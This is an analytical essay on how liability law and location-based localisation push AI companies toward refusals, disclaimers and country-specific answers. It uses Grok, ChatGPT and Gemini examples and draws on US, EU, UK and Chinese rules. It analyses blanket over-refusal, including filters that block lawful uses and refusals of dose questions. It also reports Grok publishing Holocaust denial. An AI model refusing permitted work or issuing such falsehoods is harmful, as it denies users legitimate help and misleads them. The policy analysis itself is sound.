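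*Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 96.9 per cent of GPT-4o's answers about X-rays of children's hips, using a similar definition, whereas Sharma and colleagues found that the model's disclaimers on mammograms had disappeared by November 2024. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of back pain, 82.8 per cent of answers to written questions had disclaimers, but only 28 per cent of answers about images did. The rate evidently depends heavily on what people ask and how they reach the model. None of these studies shows disclaimers increasing in response to lawsuits, and Sharma and colleagues' results count against any simple claim that legal risk has made models steadily more cautious.

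### Whether more liability would mean more refusals

Critics of liability can reasonably reply that its main effects have not arrived yet. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI is liable in the largest group of chatbot cases, so companies may still think a costly judgment is unlikely. Tone expects them to restrict their models if plaintiffs start to win, beginning with some of the most useful everyday subjects, such as identifying a cavity or choosing chemicals to clean a bathroom. He argues that developers can't check each answer in advance, so they would have to use blunt tools that could block whole subjects. He adds that even unsuccessful lawsuits are a burden, which the Supreme Court recognised in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) when it limited libel claims by public officials.

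Techdirt's *Creativity, Freedom Of Speech & Freedom Of Thought* makes the related objection that chatbot conversations are private and people often use them to work out what they think, so a refusal interferes with their thinking without protecting any audience. This is persuasive for controversial ideas but less so for questions about drug doses, where the user may be the person in danger.

Defenders of liability can answer that companies compete for users, who dislike refusals. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank that is wary of liability, argues that users and competitors can punish a company for refusing too much. Anthropic's retreat on biology within two months of launching Fable 5 supports this. Defenders also think the critics ignore the harm done by bad answers. An opinion article in Live Science argues that companies should remain responsible for the foreseeable harms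 of their products. The doctors who judged up to 13 per cent of a chatbot's answers unsafe found harm of a kind that a company can foresee and reduce. Henderson and colleagues also treat liability as a possible incentive to invest in safety.

The invented figures for the painkiller question show how both sides could be right. At one claim per billion answers, the company would keep answering to avoid losing customers. If a few large verdicts encouraged more lawsuits and the rate rose to five per billion, the company would lose 4.5 cents on each answer and only 2 cents on each refusal. It would then refuse despite the competition, unless it could make the model safer.

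A company gains more by making its model safer on common questions, because it can spread the cost over more of them. An improvement that would earn $2.5 million over a billion questions about painkillers would earn only $2,500 over a million questions about a rare disease. A company facing more lawsuits would therefore have good reason to improve its answers about painkillers, but much less reason to improve its answers about the rare disease rather than refuse.

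## Different answers in different countries and states

A company worried about one country's law can restrict its model by location instead of making it refuse everyone. This makes the most sense for history, politics and drugs, because US law protects a lot of speech on these subjects that other countries punish. Models from different countries answer such questions differently, but there is much less evidence that any one company's model changes its answers based on where the user is.

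### The same words under different laws

Suppose users ask a chatbot for a poster with a swastika, a paragraph denying that the Nazis gassed people at Auschwitz, a cheerful essay about taking cocaine and a rude poem about Turkey's president. The First Amendment would normally protect a person in the United States who published any of these.

| Output | Law | Main condition | Longest basic prison term |
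|---|---|---|---|
| Swastika poster | Germany, Criminal Code, section 86a | Public use or distribution | 3 years |
| Holocaust denial | Germany, Criminal Code, section 130(3) | Public, and capable of disturbing the public peace | 5 years |
| Holocaust denial | France, press law of 1881, article 24 bis | Communication to the public | 1 year |
| Essay praising cocaine | France, Public Health Code, article L3421-4 | Presenting drug offences in a favourable light | 5 years |
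| Rude poem | Turkey, Penal Code, article 299 | Insulting the president | 4 years |

Section 130(3) also covers approving of the Nazi genocide or playing it down, according to the English text in the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's legislation database. *JUSTICE* (2026), a Jewish lawyers' journal, gives the claim that Auschwitz was only a labour camp as an example of denial. France also forbids displaying Nazi insignia in public, but punishes it only with a fine.

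Whether the swastika poster is legal depends on its purpose as well as the user's location. German law exempts art, research, teaching and news reporting, so a history teacher may put the picture on a worksheet, but a neo-Nazi may not put it on a leaflet. A chatbot that treated all requests for swastikas from Germany the same way would either refuse lawful uses or help some users commit a crime.

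The rules on Holocaust denial apply to public statements, so a reply that only one user sees is probably not an offence until she posts it. The French drug offence does not expressly require a public statement, so it could in principle cover a private answer. It is also much wider than the American ban on drug advertising, which does not cover advocacy. French law separately recognises harm reduction, so a warning about dangerous mixtures should be safe, but a favourable description of why people enjoy ecstasy is riskier. No French prosecutor appears to have used this offence against an AI company.

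China regulates the provider of the chatbot more directly. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid output that incites people to subvert the state, harms the country's image or undermines national unity, as well as obscene material and harmful falsehoods. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content, whereas courts in the United States are still working out who counts as the author of a model's words. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model (by retraining, for example) and report to the authorities.

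Under a technical document that Chinese standards officials issued in 2024, a model in testing should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it ought to answer. Official limits on over-refusal are unusual, and this one covers only questions that the tester thinks a model should answer.

### Grok in Turkey and France

The two best-known cases concern Grok's public posts on X. On 9 July 2025 a Turkish court blocked access to some of them after authorities said the posts insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdogan, the country's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) reports that the court blocked about 50 posts and that no country had officially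 censored Grok before.

Mediaite's *Turkey Bans Elon Musk's Grok AI Chatbot for 'Insulting' President Erdoğan* reported that Turkey had blocked the whole chatbot. Reuters' narrower report fits better with a September court order banning Grok's entire X account. Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* reports that the court used article 8/A of Law 5651, which allows restrictions to protect national security and public order. X had not carried out the order when Bianet published.

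A Turkish court can ban access to a post without finding anyone who intended the insult, which avoids the problem that Florida's prosecutors face with ChatGPT. The ban works only if the platform or the internet providers apply it.

In France, prosecutors are examining Grok in a criminal investigation. In November 2025, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection against typhus. The post had a million views and was still up two days later, according to *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*. DW reports that Grok later called the post wrong. Paris prosecutors added the post to an existing investigation of X, which began with a lawmaker's complaint about biased algorithms, according to PBS's *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation*. European Jewish Congress' *French authorities probing Grok AI over "Holocaust-denying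 comments"* quotes the prosecutors as saying that "the functioning of the AI will be analyzed".

French press law generally exempts companies from criminal liability for press offences and holds the publication's director responsible or, failing that, the author. Neither role easily fits a post that a model wrote and published by itself, unless a court treats running Grok's account as directing a publication.

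The inquiry has since grown. Elon Musk did not appear for questioning in April 2026, and in May the prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place xAI, X Corp, Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, under formal investigation, which can lead to a trial. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) describes suspicions about algorithms, fraudulent data and sexual images but does not mention Auschwitz, so the Holocaust post may be a small part of the case. No court appears to have ruled on it by early December 2026.

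### How a service adapts

A company that decides to geofence a model has to take several steps.

1. It estimates where the user is, usually by looking up her IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) in a commercial database. It can check the result against her billing address, phone number or phone's location.
2. It chooses the rules for that place. Its lawyers need a list that matches places with subjects and products, since a rule about public statements may cover a bot that posts on X but not a private chat.
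3. It applies the rules. The cheapest way is to add an instruction that the model reads before the user's question. The company can also filter questions and answers, switch off a feature such as image editing, or train a separate version of the model.
4. If none of this would satisfy the law at a reasonable cost, it leaves the market.

Each method has a different drawback. A user may persuade the model to ignore an instruction. A filter is harder to get around that way, but it may block a history teacher as well as a neo-Nazi. Switching off a feature is reliable, but everyone in the country loses it, including people with lawful uses.

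Courts were telling websites to restrict content by country long before chatbots existed. In 2000 a Paris court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi objects. Experts told the judge that IP addresses would show that about 70 per cent of users in France were there, and that asking people to declare their nationality could raise the figure to about 90 per cent. Yahoo soon banned most of these objects from its auctions everywhere.

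Location databases have improved since then. *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) notes that earlier research found them generally reliable for identifying the country. They are less reliable for identifying US states. When the social network Bluesky blocked Mississippi in August 2025, some people elsewhere lost access because of how their mobile carriers routed traffic.

### Where it fails

Travellers are a fairly minor problem. A German on holiday in Chicago gets American answers, which is usually what the law requires, since most of these laws depend on where people publish or receive the material. The result is stranger for someone who starts a novel with a chatbot's help in Chicago and finds that the model won't continue the same chapter in Munich.

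False locations are a more serious problem. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a computer somewhere else, so someone in Ankara can appear to be in Amsterdam. *Where You Are Changes What You Get* (2026) reports that websites detect VPN traffic and treat it differently. A chatbot company could also apply its strictest rules to anyone who uses a VPN, but this would restrict the many people who use one for work or privacy.

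A company also can't see users directly when they reach its model through another company's product. If a travel agency's app sends questions to OpenAI's model from a server in Virginia, OpenAI sees the server's location, not that of the customer in Istanbul. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says the model can't tell in such cases whether there is a separate end user. The app's operator is in a better position to apply local law, but it may be a small firm that doesn't know Turkish criminal law.

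Developers cannot geofence a model that people download and run themselves. They can only build one country's rules into the model for everybody, and users can then train those rules out. In 2025, the US company Perplexity released a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions that Chinese censors forbid.

### When local versions pay

Suppose a feature is worth $2 a year to each of a service's 100 million users, and a jurisdiction with 4 per cent of those users bans it. Dropping the feature everywhere loses $200 million a year, while dropping it only there loses $8 million. The $192 million difference would pay for substantial legal and engineering work. A service with 100,000 users would save only $192,000, which might not cover the cost of following the law, locating users and testing filters.

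The company can also leave the country or state altogether. The table uses invented figures of $1 million a year for the cost of localising and $10 a year for the value of the whole service to each user.

| Response | Loss with 100 million users | Loss with 100,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the feature everywhere | $200 million | $200,000 |
| Drop it only in the place that bans it | $9 million | $1,008,000 |
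| Leave that place | $40 million | $40,000 |

The large service should localise and the small one should leave. With these figures, localising becomes the cheapest choice at just over 3 million users. If the company earned only a quarter of the value its users get, it would need 12.5 million users before localising was worth the cost, so companies will localise less often than their users would like. Each additional place with a different rule adds to the cost.

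Bluesky's decision in Mississippi fits this pattern. The company said its small team could not spare the resources to build the age checks and parental consent system that the state required.

Dropping a feature everywhere makes sense when it is worth little. In the example, the small service would prefer this to leaving only if the feature were worth less than 40 cents a year to each user. In 2024, shortly after an Indian minister accused Google's chatbot Gemini of breaking Indian law with an answer about the prime minister, Google stopped Gemini from answering many questions about elections, in India and elsewhere. Google described the change as caution in a year of many elections. It may also be partly explained by the low value of these answers, which probably earned Google little money and caused it a lot of trouble.

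### What developers promise and do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* says that localisation should not override its binding principles, "except as it relates to legal compliance". *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), also from OpenAI, says that localisation may change ChatGPT's language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the response is supposed to tell the user what type of information is missing and why. It is also supposed to mark anything added. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI promises never to use its hidden instructions to make ChatGPT less objective on purpose.

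Those promises are easy to keep when the law bans a falsehood. A chatbot that declines to deny the Holocaust in Germany still gives an accurate account of Auschwitz. The promises are much harder to keep when the law bans criticism of a ruler, because an account of his government that leaves out the criticism is unbalanced, even with a notice that something is missing.

Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reports that OpenAI is working with G42, an AI company chaired by the president's brother, on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). OpenAI would fine-tune an existing model, which is far cheaper than building a new one. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The ordinary ChatGPT would stay available in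 the UAE and would show a notice where Emirati law prohibits an answer. OpenAI's promises about balance and notices cover products it offers directly to consumers, so they may not apply to the government's version.

OpenAI's other announced project is less controversial. It is testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum.

Companies have also withdrawn or changed products in particular places. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. In 2024, Meta withheld some image-reading Llama models from the European Union, blaming unpredictable regulation. The maker of Ash, a therapy chatbot, blocked users in Illinois after the state restricted AI therapy, and xAI changed Grok's image tools for Minnesota. Few of these cases concern what a general-purpose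 model says in text. Companies seem more willing to switch off a product or an image tool in one place than to publish a list of subjects on which their model answers differently there.

### What the studies have measured

A model's answers could vary with the country of the company that made it, the language of the question or the user's location. Only variation by the user's location is evidence of geofencing, and researchers have mostly studied the first two.

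The company's country clearly matters for Chinese models. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) put 2,303 questions to Chinese and foreign models and found that the Chinese ones complied more with China's rules in every category. The gap was widest on ideological subjects, such as socialist values, and smaller on widely shared norms, such as commercial law. One would expect this pattern if content law shaped the models, since countries agree far more about fraud than about the Communist Party. But Chinese developers might also train their models this way to avoid trouble with officials, even if no law specifically requires it.

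*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested models with questions about political figures and found that some Chinese companies' models refused more often when the figure was Chinese. Wenxiaoyan, a popular chatbot in China, showed no clear pattern of this kind. The researchers warn that some apparent refusals only meant that the model had never heard of the person. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that each model's refusal rate stayed much the same whichever country the content came from.

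*R1dacted* (2025) offers a way to separate a national rule from ordinary caution. It compares DeepSeek R1 with models such as OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini, and classes a refusal as "local censorship" only if R1 refuses a question that the other models answer. If all the models refuse to explain how to build a bomb, R1's refusal is not evidence about Chinese law.

*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) tested four American and three Chinese models and found that the jurisdiction they assumed depended on the language of the question. Language is a poor guide to a user's location. A tenant in Texas who asks in Spanish about an eviction notice needs to know Texas law, and an answer based on Spanish or Mexican law could lead to her losing the flat.

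The effect of location is hard to isolate. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) used automated accounts in five European countries and several parts of the United States. In Europe the researchers changed the browser's language along with the location, for example using Polish in Poland, so only their American comparison, where all the searches were in English, can separate the two effects. Using VPNs creates another problem. *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* found that the choice of VPN significantly affected where traffic went in eight of the 14 countries it examined. *Where You Are Changes What You Get* avoided this by using computers in Algeria, Germany, India, the UAE and the United States, but it studied websites, not chatbots.

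A proper test would ask the same app the same questions in the same language from computers in two countries, using questions whose answers are lawful in only one of them. Some of the material already exists. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) built requests for help with illegal acts from Chinese and American court judgments, and *SafeLawBench* (2025) bases its safety questions on the law of mainland China and Hong Kong. Until somebody runs such a test, OpenAI's statements and the reporting on the UAE are better evidence of geofenced answers than any benchmark.

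### How far a US state can reach

US states can't usually punish the speech that Germany and Turkey punish, but state laws on therapy, images and children's safety already differ. Congress can override (preempt) state laws. If it doesn't, the main limits on a state that regulates a national service come from the Constitution's commerce clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states.

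Courts have long read the Commerce Clause as restricting the states. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law that tied the state's beer prices to prices in neighbouring states, and wrote that a state may not control commerce that takes place wholly outside its borders. AI companies could argue that a state rule about how they train a model does this, since a company trains the model once for the whole country.

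*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made that argument much weaker. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs. The Court rejected the producers' challenge, holding that large effects on other states are not enough by themselves to invalidate a state law. By analogy, a state could probably require that any chatbot offered to its residents has passed certain tests, even if the developer does all its work in another state. A state still can't discriminate against outside companies or impose a burden on interstate trade that clearly exceeds the local benefit. A third state would also be vulnerable to a legal challenge if it tried to regulate a conversation between a company in California and a user in Ohio.

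Better geofencing helps the states in this argument. In *American Booksellers Foundation v. Dean* (2003), the Second Circuit struck down a Vermont law on online material harmful to minors, partly because website owners could not easily keep their material out of Vermont. A company that already treats Minnesota's users differently would struggle to make that argument today. A company that knows where its users are can also be easier to sue. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the Ninth Circuit let a Californian sue an online payments company in California, partly because the company allegedly knew that his device was there.

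Court orders could make the problem worse than statutes do. Florida wants a halt to development, and Texas wants an evaluator for OpenAI's new models. Either order would affect users in every state, and geofencing could not limit the effect to one.

### Democratic law and censorship

The case for adapting a model's answers to each country's laws is that people in a democracy may decide what speech to punish. Germans have good historical reasons for banning Holocaust denial, and an American company has no obvious right to replace their judgement with the First Amendment. Localising also keeps one country's laws from restricting users elsewhere. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, so a model that obeyed every country's speech laws everywhere could not write a joke insulting President Erdogan for a user in Canada.

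The objection to geofencing is that any government can use it. Once a company can block an answer in Germany, it can't tell Turkey or the UAE that blocking one there is technically impossible. Geofencing also gives the company a record of where each user is and what he asked, which the police can demand. A Turkish user who asks for a rude poem may only be refused, but the record will still show that he asked.

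A company that follows only the laws it considers legitimate makes itself the judge of foreign parliaments, so it would do better to rely on human rights rulings where they exist. In *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that a conviction for insulting the president under article 299 violated freedom of expression, and said that Turkey should change the article. In *Pastörs v. Germany* (2019), it rejected the complaint of a German politician convicted over a speech that denied the Holocaust. These rulings give a company a principled reason to obey the German law and resist the Turkish one. China and the UAE are outside the court's authority, and a company that refuses to censor there will probably have to leave, in which case its users would lose even the answers that those governments allow.

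## Proposed and new liability rules for AI companies

Most of the laws that lead companies to refuse questions or geofence their models are older than chatbots. Since 2025, legislators in the United States and Europe have been writing rules specifically for AI companies, and some of the proposals conflict. The White House wants to protect developers when someone else uses their models to commit a crime, while Florida's attorney general wants to fine developers in such cases.

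These rules can be compared using the example of the woman who has taken eight painkillers and asks a chatbot whether she can take two more. Her eight 500-milligram acetaminophen tablets already reach the usual daily limit for a healthy adult. The chatbot tells her she can take two more, and her liver fails after she does.

| What triggers liability | Can she recover from the company? | What the company must do | What it might refuse |
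|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, if the wrongdoing was somebody else's (a shield) | Only if existing law allows it | Nothing new | No more than now |
| A warning that the company ignored | Only if somebody had already reported the error | Block the reported error, however the model words it | Questions close to a reported error |
| Carelessness | Yes, if the company skipped a reasonable precaution | Test for foreseeable mistakes and fix them | Rare questions that are expensive to test |
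| A defective product | Yes, even if the company was careful | The same, and pay for the defects that remain | Questions that earn less than the injuries cost |
| A role in a crime | No, because nobody committed one | Look for criminal users | Questions about lethal doses |

### Shields for developers

The White House published a framework for AI legislation on 20 March 2026. According to the law firm Proskauer, the framework asks Congress to limit the penalties that states can impose on developers when third parties use their models to break the law. This protection could go further than Section 230 by covering text that the model itself wrote, as long as someone else committed the unlawful act. But the framework would also preserve states' general laws, such as those on fraud and child protection, so Proskauer finds the limits of the protection unclear.

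The shield would matter most in cases like Florida's investigation of OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting, but the word "penalties" may not cover damages. If it doesn't, the shield would prevent Florida from punishing OpenAI, but Vandana Joshi could still sue the company over her husband's death.

The shield would not affect the woman with the painkillers, because neither she nor anyone else broke the law. If a user overdosed on sedatives he had bought illegally, a company might argue that the shield applies because the overdose was a third party's unlawful use of its model. That reading is weak, since the illegal act was buying the drug, not asking about it, but Congress would do well to rule it out expressly.

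The Federal Trade Commission has already acted on a similar view of AI tools. In December 2025 it set aside an order against the writing assistant Rytr, which people could use to write fake reviews. The commission objected that the order condemned a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids companies to develop or deploy AI with the intention of encouraging suicide, violence or crime. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and a company isn't liable under it merely because somebody else used its system in a forbidden way. This protection doesn't apply to other laws, so it did not stop Texas from suing OpenAI under older consumer law in October.

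An Illinois bill of 2026, SB 3444, would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause a billion dollars of damage. The protection would apply only if the developer had published its safety plans and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Offering the most protection where the harm is greatest seems odd, though a company facing a ruinous claim may have no money left for the victims anyway.

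The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from liability when a doctor, lawyer or other professional relies on their model, provided they publish information about how the model works and what it does badly. For example, if a pharmacist repeated a model's wrong answer to a patient and the patient was harmed, the patient could sue the pharmacist, but not the developer unless it had been reckless. This is reasonable when the pharmacist can look up the right dose in a minute, but harder to defend when the pharmacist can't check the answer, because the loss then falls on someone with no control over how often the model is wrong.

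### Liability after a warning

In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), an article about defamation, Eugene Volokh proposed a "notice-and-blocking" rule. A company would be liable if it failed to take reasonable steps to block a particular false accusation after somebody showed it that its model kept making that accusation. Volokh based the rule on US copyright law, under which a website keeps its legal protection by removing pirated material that the copyright owner reports.

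Removal works for a pirated film because the file stays the same. A language model writes its answer afresh each time, so the company has to recognise the same accusation in different words. In defamation cases it can at least search for the victim's name. In late 2024 users discovered that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. The block stopped the falsehood but also prevented ChatGPT from discussing anyone else called Brian Hood.

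A company can't catch wrong advice about acetaminophen doses by searching for a particular name or phrase, because the same mistake can be worded as "You can take two more", "another gram is fine" or "ten tablets is within the limit". A filter that looked for similar wording would also block "You can't take two more", a warning that might prevent liver damage. The company could use another AI model to judge what each answer means, but that model would also make mistakes, and it might be cheaper to refuse every question about the maximum dose.

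The woman would probably get nothing under Volokh's rule, since the first person to be badly hurt is often the one who reports the error. Some reports would also be wrong. A drug maker could report an accurate warning about its product as false, and an AI company that risks liability only by ignoring reports has little reason to dispute them. The rule therefore suits defamation, where the person reporting the error knows the facts of her own life, much better than it suits medicine.

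### Duties of care and defective products

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would make it easier to sue AI developers. It would define AI systems as products and let people sue a developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect. A deployer would also be liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. State and federal attorneys general could also sue. Companies could not use their terms of service to escape these claims, and states could keep stricter rules.

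The mushroom-guide case, *Winter*, is the main obstacle to arguing that a chatbot's answer is a product. Under the Act, the woman would not have to make that argument. But Congress can't override the First Amendment, so a company could still object that the law punished it for an idea.

Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft of a broader bill in March 2026. According to *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, by the law firm Manatt, it would require developers to take reasonable care to reduce foreseeable harms. Developers and deployers would share liability, and injured people could sue. The draft would also repeal Section 230 after two years. Repeal would change less for chatbots than for social networks, because Section 230 probably does not cover text that a model composes. It could still matter if a chatbot copied advice word for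 word from a health forum. Manatt thinks the draft is unlikely to advance in its present form but expects parts of it to reappear in narrower bills.

Liability for carelessness and liability for defects lead to different amounts of refusal by AI models. Suppose users ask a model 100 million questions a year about painkillers, and its mistakes cause two serious injuries costing $3 million each. Better training costs $2 million a year and prevents one of them. The company earns half a cent per answer and loses 2 cents per refusal because some customers leave.

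| Choice | Result if the company pays only when careless | Result if it pays for every injury |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without the training | Loses $5.5 million | Loses $5.5 million |
| Answer with the training | Loses $1.5 million | Loses $4.5 million |
| Refuse | Loses $2 million | Loses $2 million |

A company liable only for carelessness will train the model and keep answering, while one liable for every injury will refuse to answer, even though users may value the answers at far more than $3 million a year. The advantage of the stricter rule is that it compensates the woman even if the company did everything reasonable. Real product law lies between the two columns, since she would still have to prove a defect and the company could argue that a more cautious design would be worse overall.

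California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. So the company can't treat the model as a separate wrongdoer, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot, but it can still argue that it was careful or that something else caused the injury.

### Paying for a role in a crime

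In September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring for companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes. He also wants criminal penalties.

The woman would get nothing under this rule, because nobody committed a crime against her. But a man might ask how many crushed tablets his wife could swallow without noticing, and then poison her. Any pharmacology textbook gives lethal doses, and a parent whose toddler has swallowed some tablets urgently needs that information. The company would have to tell the man from the parent by a few lines of text. If every mistake could bring a fine, the company's safest course would be to answer neither, or to give both only the number of a poison centre. That reply is quite good for the parent, but the same caution would be much worse for a nurse or a novelist.

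The law's effect would depend heavily on what the legislature means by a role. If Florida had to prove that the company knew of the man's plan, the law would add little to existing accomplice law except larger penalties. Without that requirement, the company would be paying for crimes that its model had made only slightly easier, which libraries and telephone companies don't have to do. Outside monitoring might do more good than the fines, since a monitor could check whether the company had a sensible process for handling threats without judging each answer.

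### The European Union

European law has separate rules for services that host other people's material, for makers of models, and for compensation for harm.

The Digital Services Act protects hosting services from liability for illegal material that their users supply, as long as they don't know about it and act quickly when they find out. This is close to Volokh's notice rule and applies to every kind of illegal content. The exemption fits generative AI badly because it covers information "provided by" a user, and the Act's preamble excludes information that the service itself provides. The woman provided only the question, not the answer. A Hamburg court took a similar view in September 2025, when it treated a post by Grok as xAI's own statement and ordered xAI to stop repeating the post's false claim that the campaign group Campact lived on taxpayers' money.

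The Act imposes extra duties on very large search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025, and in early 2026 the European Commission was still considering whether to designate it. The Act defines a search engine as a service that searches, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". ChatGPT fits this definition when it searches the web, but not obviously when it answers from its training alone, as it probably would for a question about painkillers. Designation would require OpenAI to assess and reduce risks to public health, and it could be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide revenue for failing to do so. Users can claim compensation for harm caused by a breach of the Act, but the woman would have to link her injury to a failure in OpenAI's risk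 assessment.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for "systemic" risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. These duties address disasters more than single harmful answers, such as a wrong drug dose. The EU's code of practice for the most powerful models concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and large-scale manipulation. The AI Act also gives a person harmed by a wrong dose no right to damages. The Commission proposed a separate directive to help people sue over AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

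That leaves the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product without any proof of carelessness, and the directive expressly includes software. It helps the woman in several ways:

- A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses.
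- If the technology makes her case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that she has shown to be likely.
- The company can't exclude its liability by contract.
- If a pharmacy chain had built the chatbot on OpenAI's model, she could sue the chain as manufacturer, and OpenAI as the maker of a defective component.

The last point differs from New York's S7263, which would excuse a developer that only licenses its model to others.

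Her difficulty is that the directive's preamble says information is not a product, and gives the contents of e-books as an example. The EU's Court of Justice reached the same result under the old directive in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the mistake was in the advice, not the physical newspaper.

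A chatbot's maker will certainly cite *Krone*. The woman can answer that the newspaper only printed the columnist's mistake, whereas the software produced the mistake itself while doing what its maker built it to do. Similarly, few people would see only an information problem when a navigation program sends a lorry under a low bridge. Her answer seems stronger, at least for errors the company could have found by testing, but national courts will probably disagree with one another until the Court of Justice decides.

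If her claim succeeds, the company has to pay even for mistakes it could not reasonably have prevented. However, unless a member state removes this defence, the company is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Advice on acetaminophen would not qualify, since any company can test it. The defence may cover an unusual drug interaction that no one had described, and so reduce the pressure to refuse difficult questions.

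### The United Kingdom

Britain's Online Safety Act originally left out many chatbots that only talk to their users. After the Grok scandal, the government announced in February 2026 that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots, and it sought the power to do so through the Crime and Policing legislation.

The Act deals with the missing guilty mind by requiring a service, when it decides whether something a bot wrote is illegal, to consider the state of mind of the person who may be assumed to control the bot. This works if somebody builds a bot to sell drugs. It gives a clear but unhelpful result for the painkiller answer, because nobody who controlled the chatbot meant to harm the woman. Bad medical advice is not in itself a crime, and the Act's offence of sending false messages requires the sender to know they are false.

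So even a chatbot that the Act fully covered could give her the same answer without breaching the duties on illegal content. The change should matter more for bots that encourage suicide or produce abuse images. It may also lead companies to refuse to answer frank questions about illegal drugs, if they cannot easily distinguish between helping with a drug sale and advising someone on how to take less.

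The woman would have to rely on negligence or the Consumer Protection Act 1987 for compensation. The Act makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but it defines a product as goods or electricity, and lawyers have long doubted that it covers software supplied online. The EU's new directive does not apply in the United Kingdom, except in Northern Ireland, so a patient in Dublin could have a claim that a patient in London would not.

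### Preemption in the United States

The U.S. Congress could preempt, or override, any of the state rules with a federal law. That law could set a ceiling, which would bar states from imposing stricter requirements, or a floor, which would allow them to.

A president can't preempt state laws by himself, so President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 left state AI laws in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. It also barred states with AI laws it considers "onerous" from some federal broadband money. A state can ignore the order if it is willing to lose that money and defend the lawsuits.

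Congress has been reluctant to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. The White House tried again in June 2026, proposing that Congress block state AI laws in exchange for passing a children's online safety act, protection against digital replicas and federal age checks (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). Free-speech groups objected.

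Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in the same month. It would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, it would leave in place general laws, common-law remedies such as negligence suits, and laws on the use or deployment of AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the act would not affect rules on companion bots and commercial chatbots but could preempt the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Those laws require the makers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

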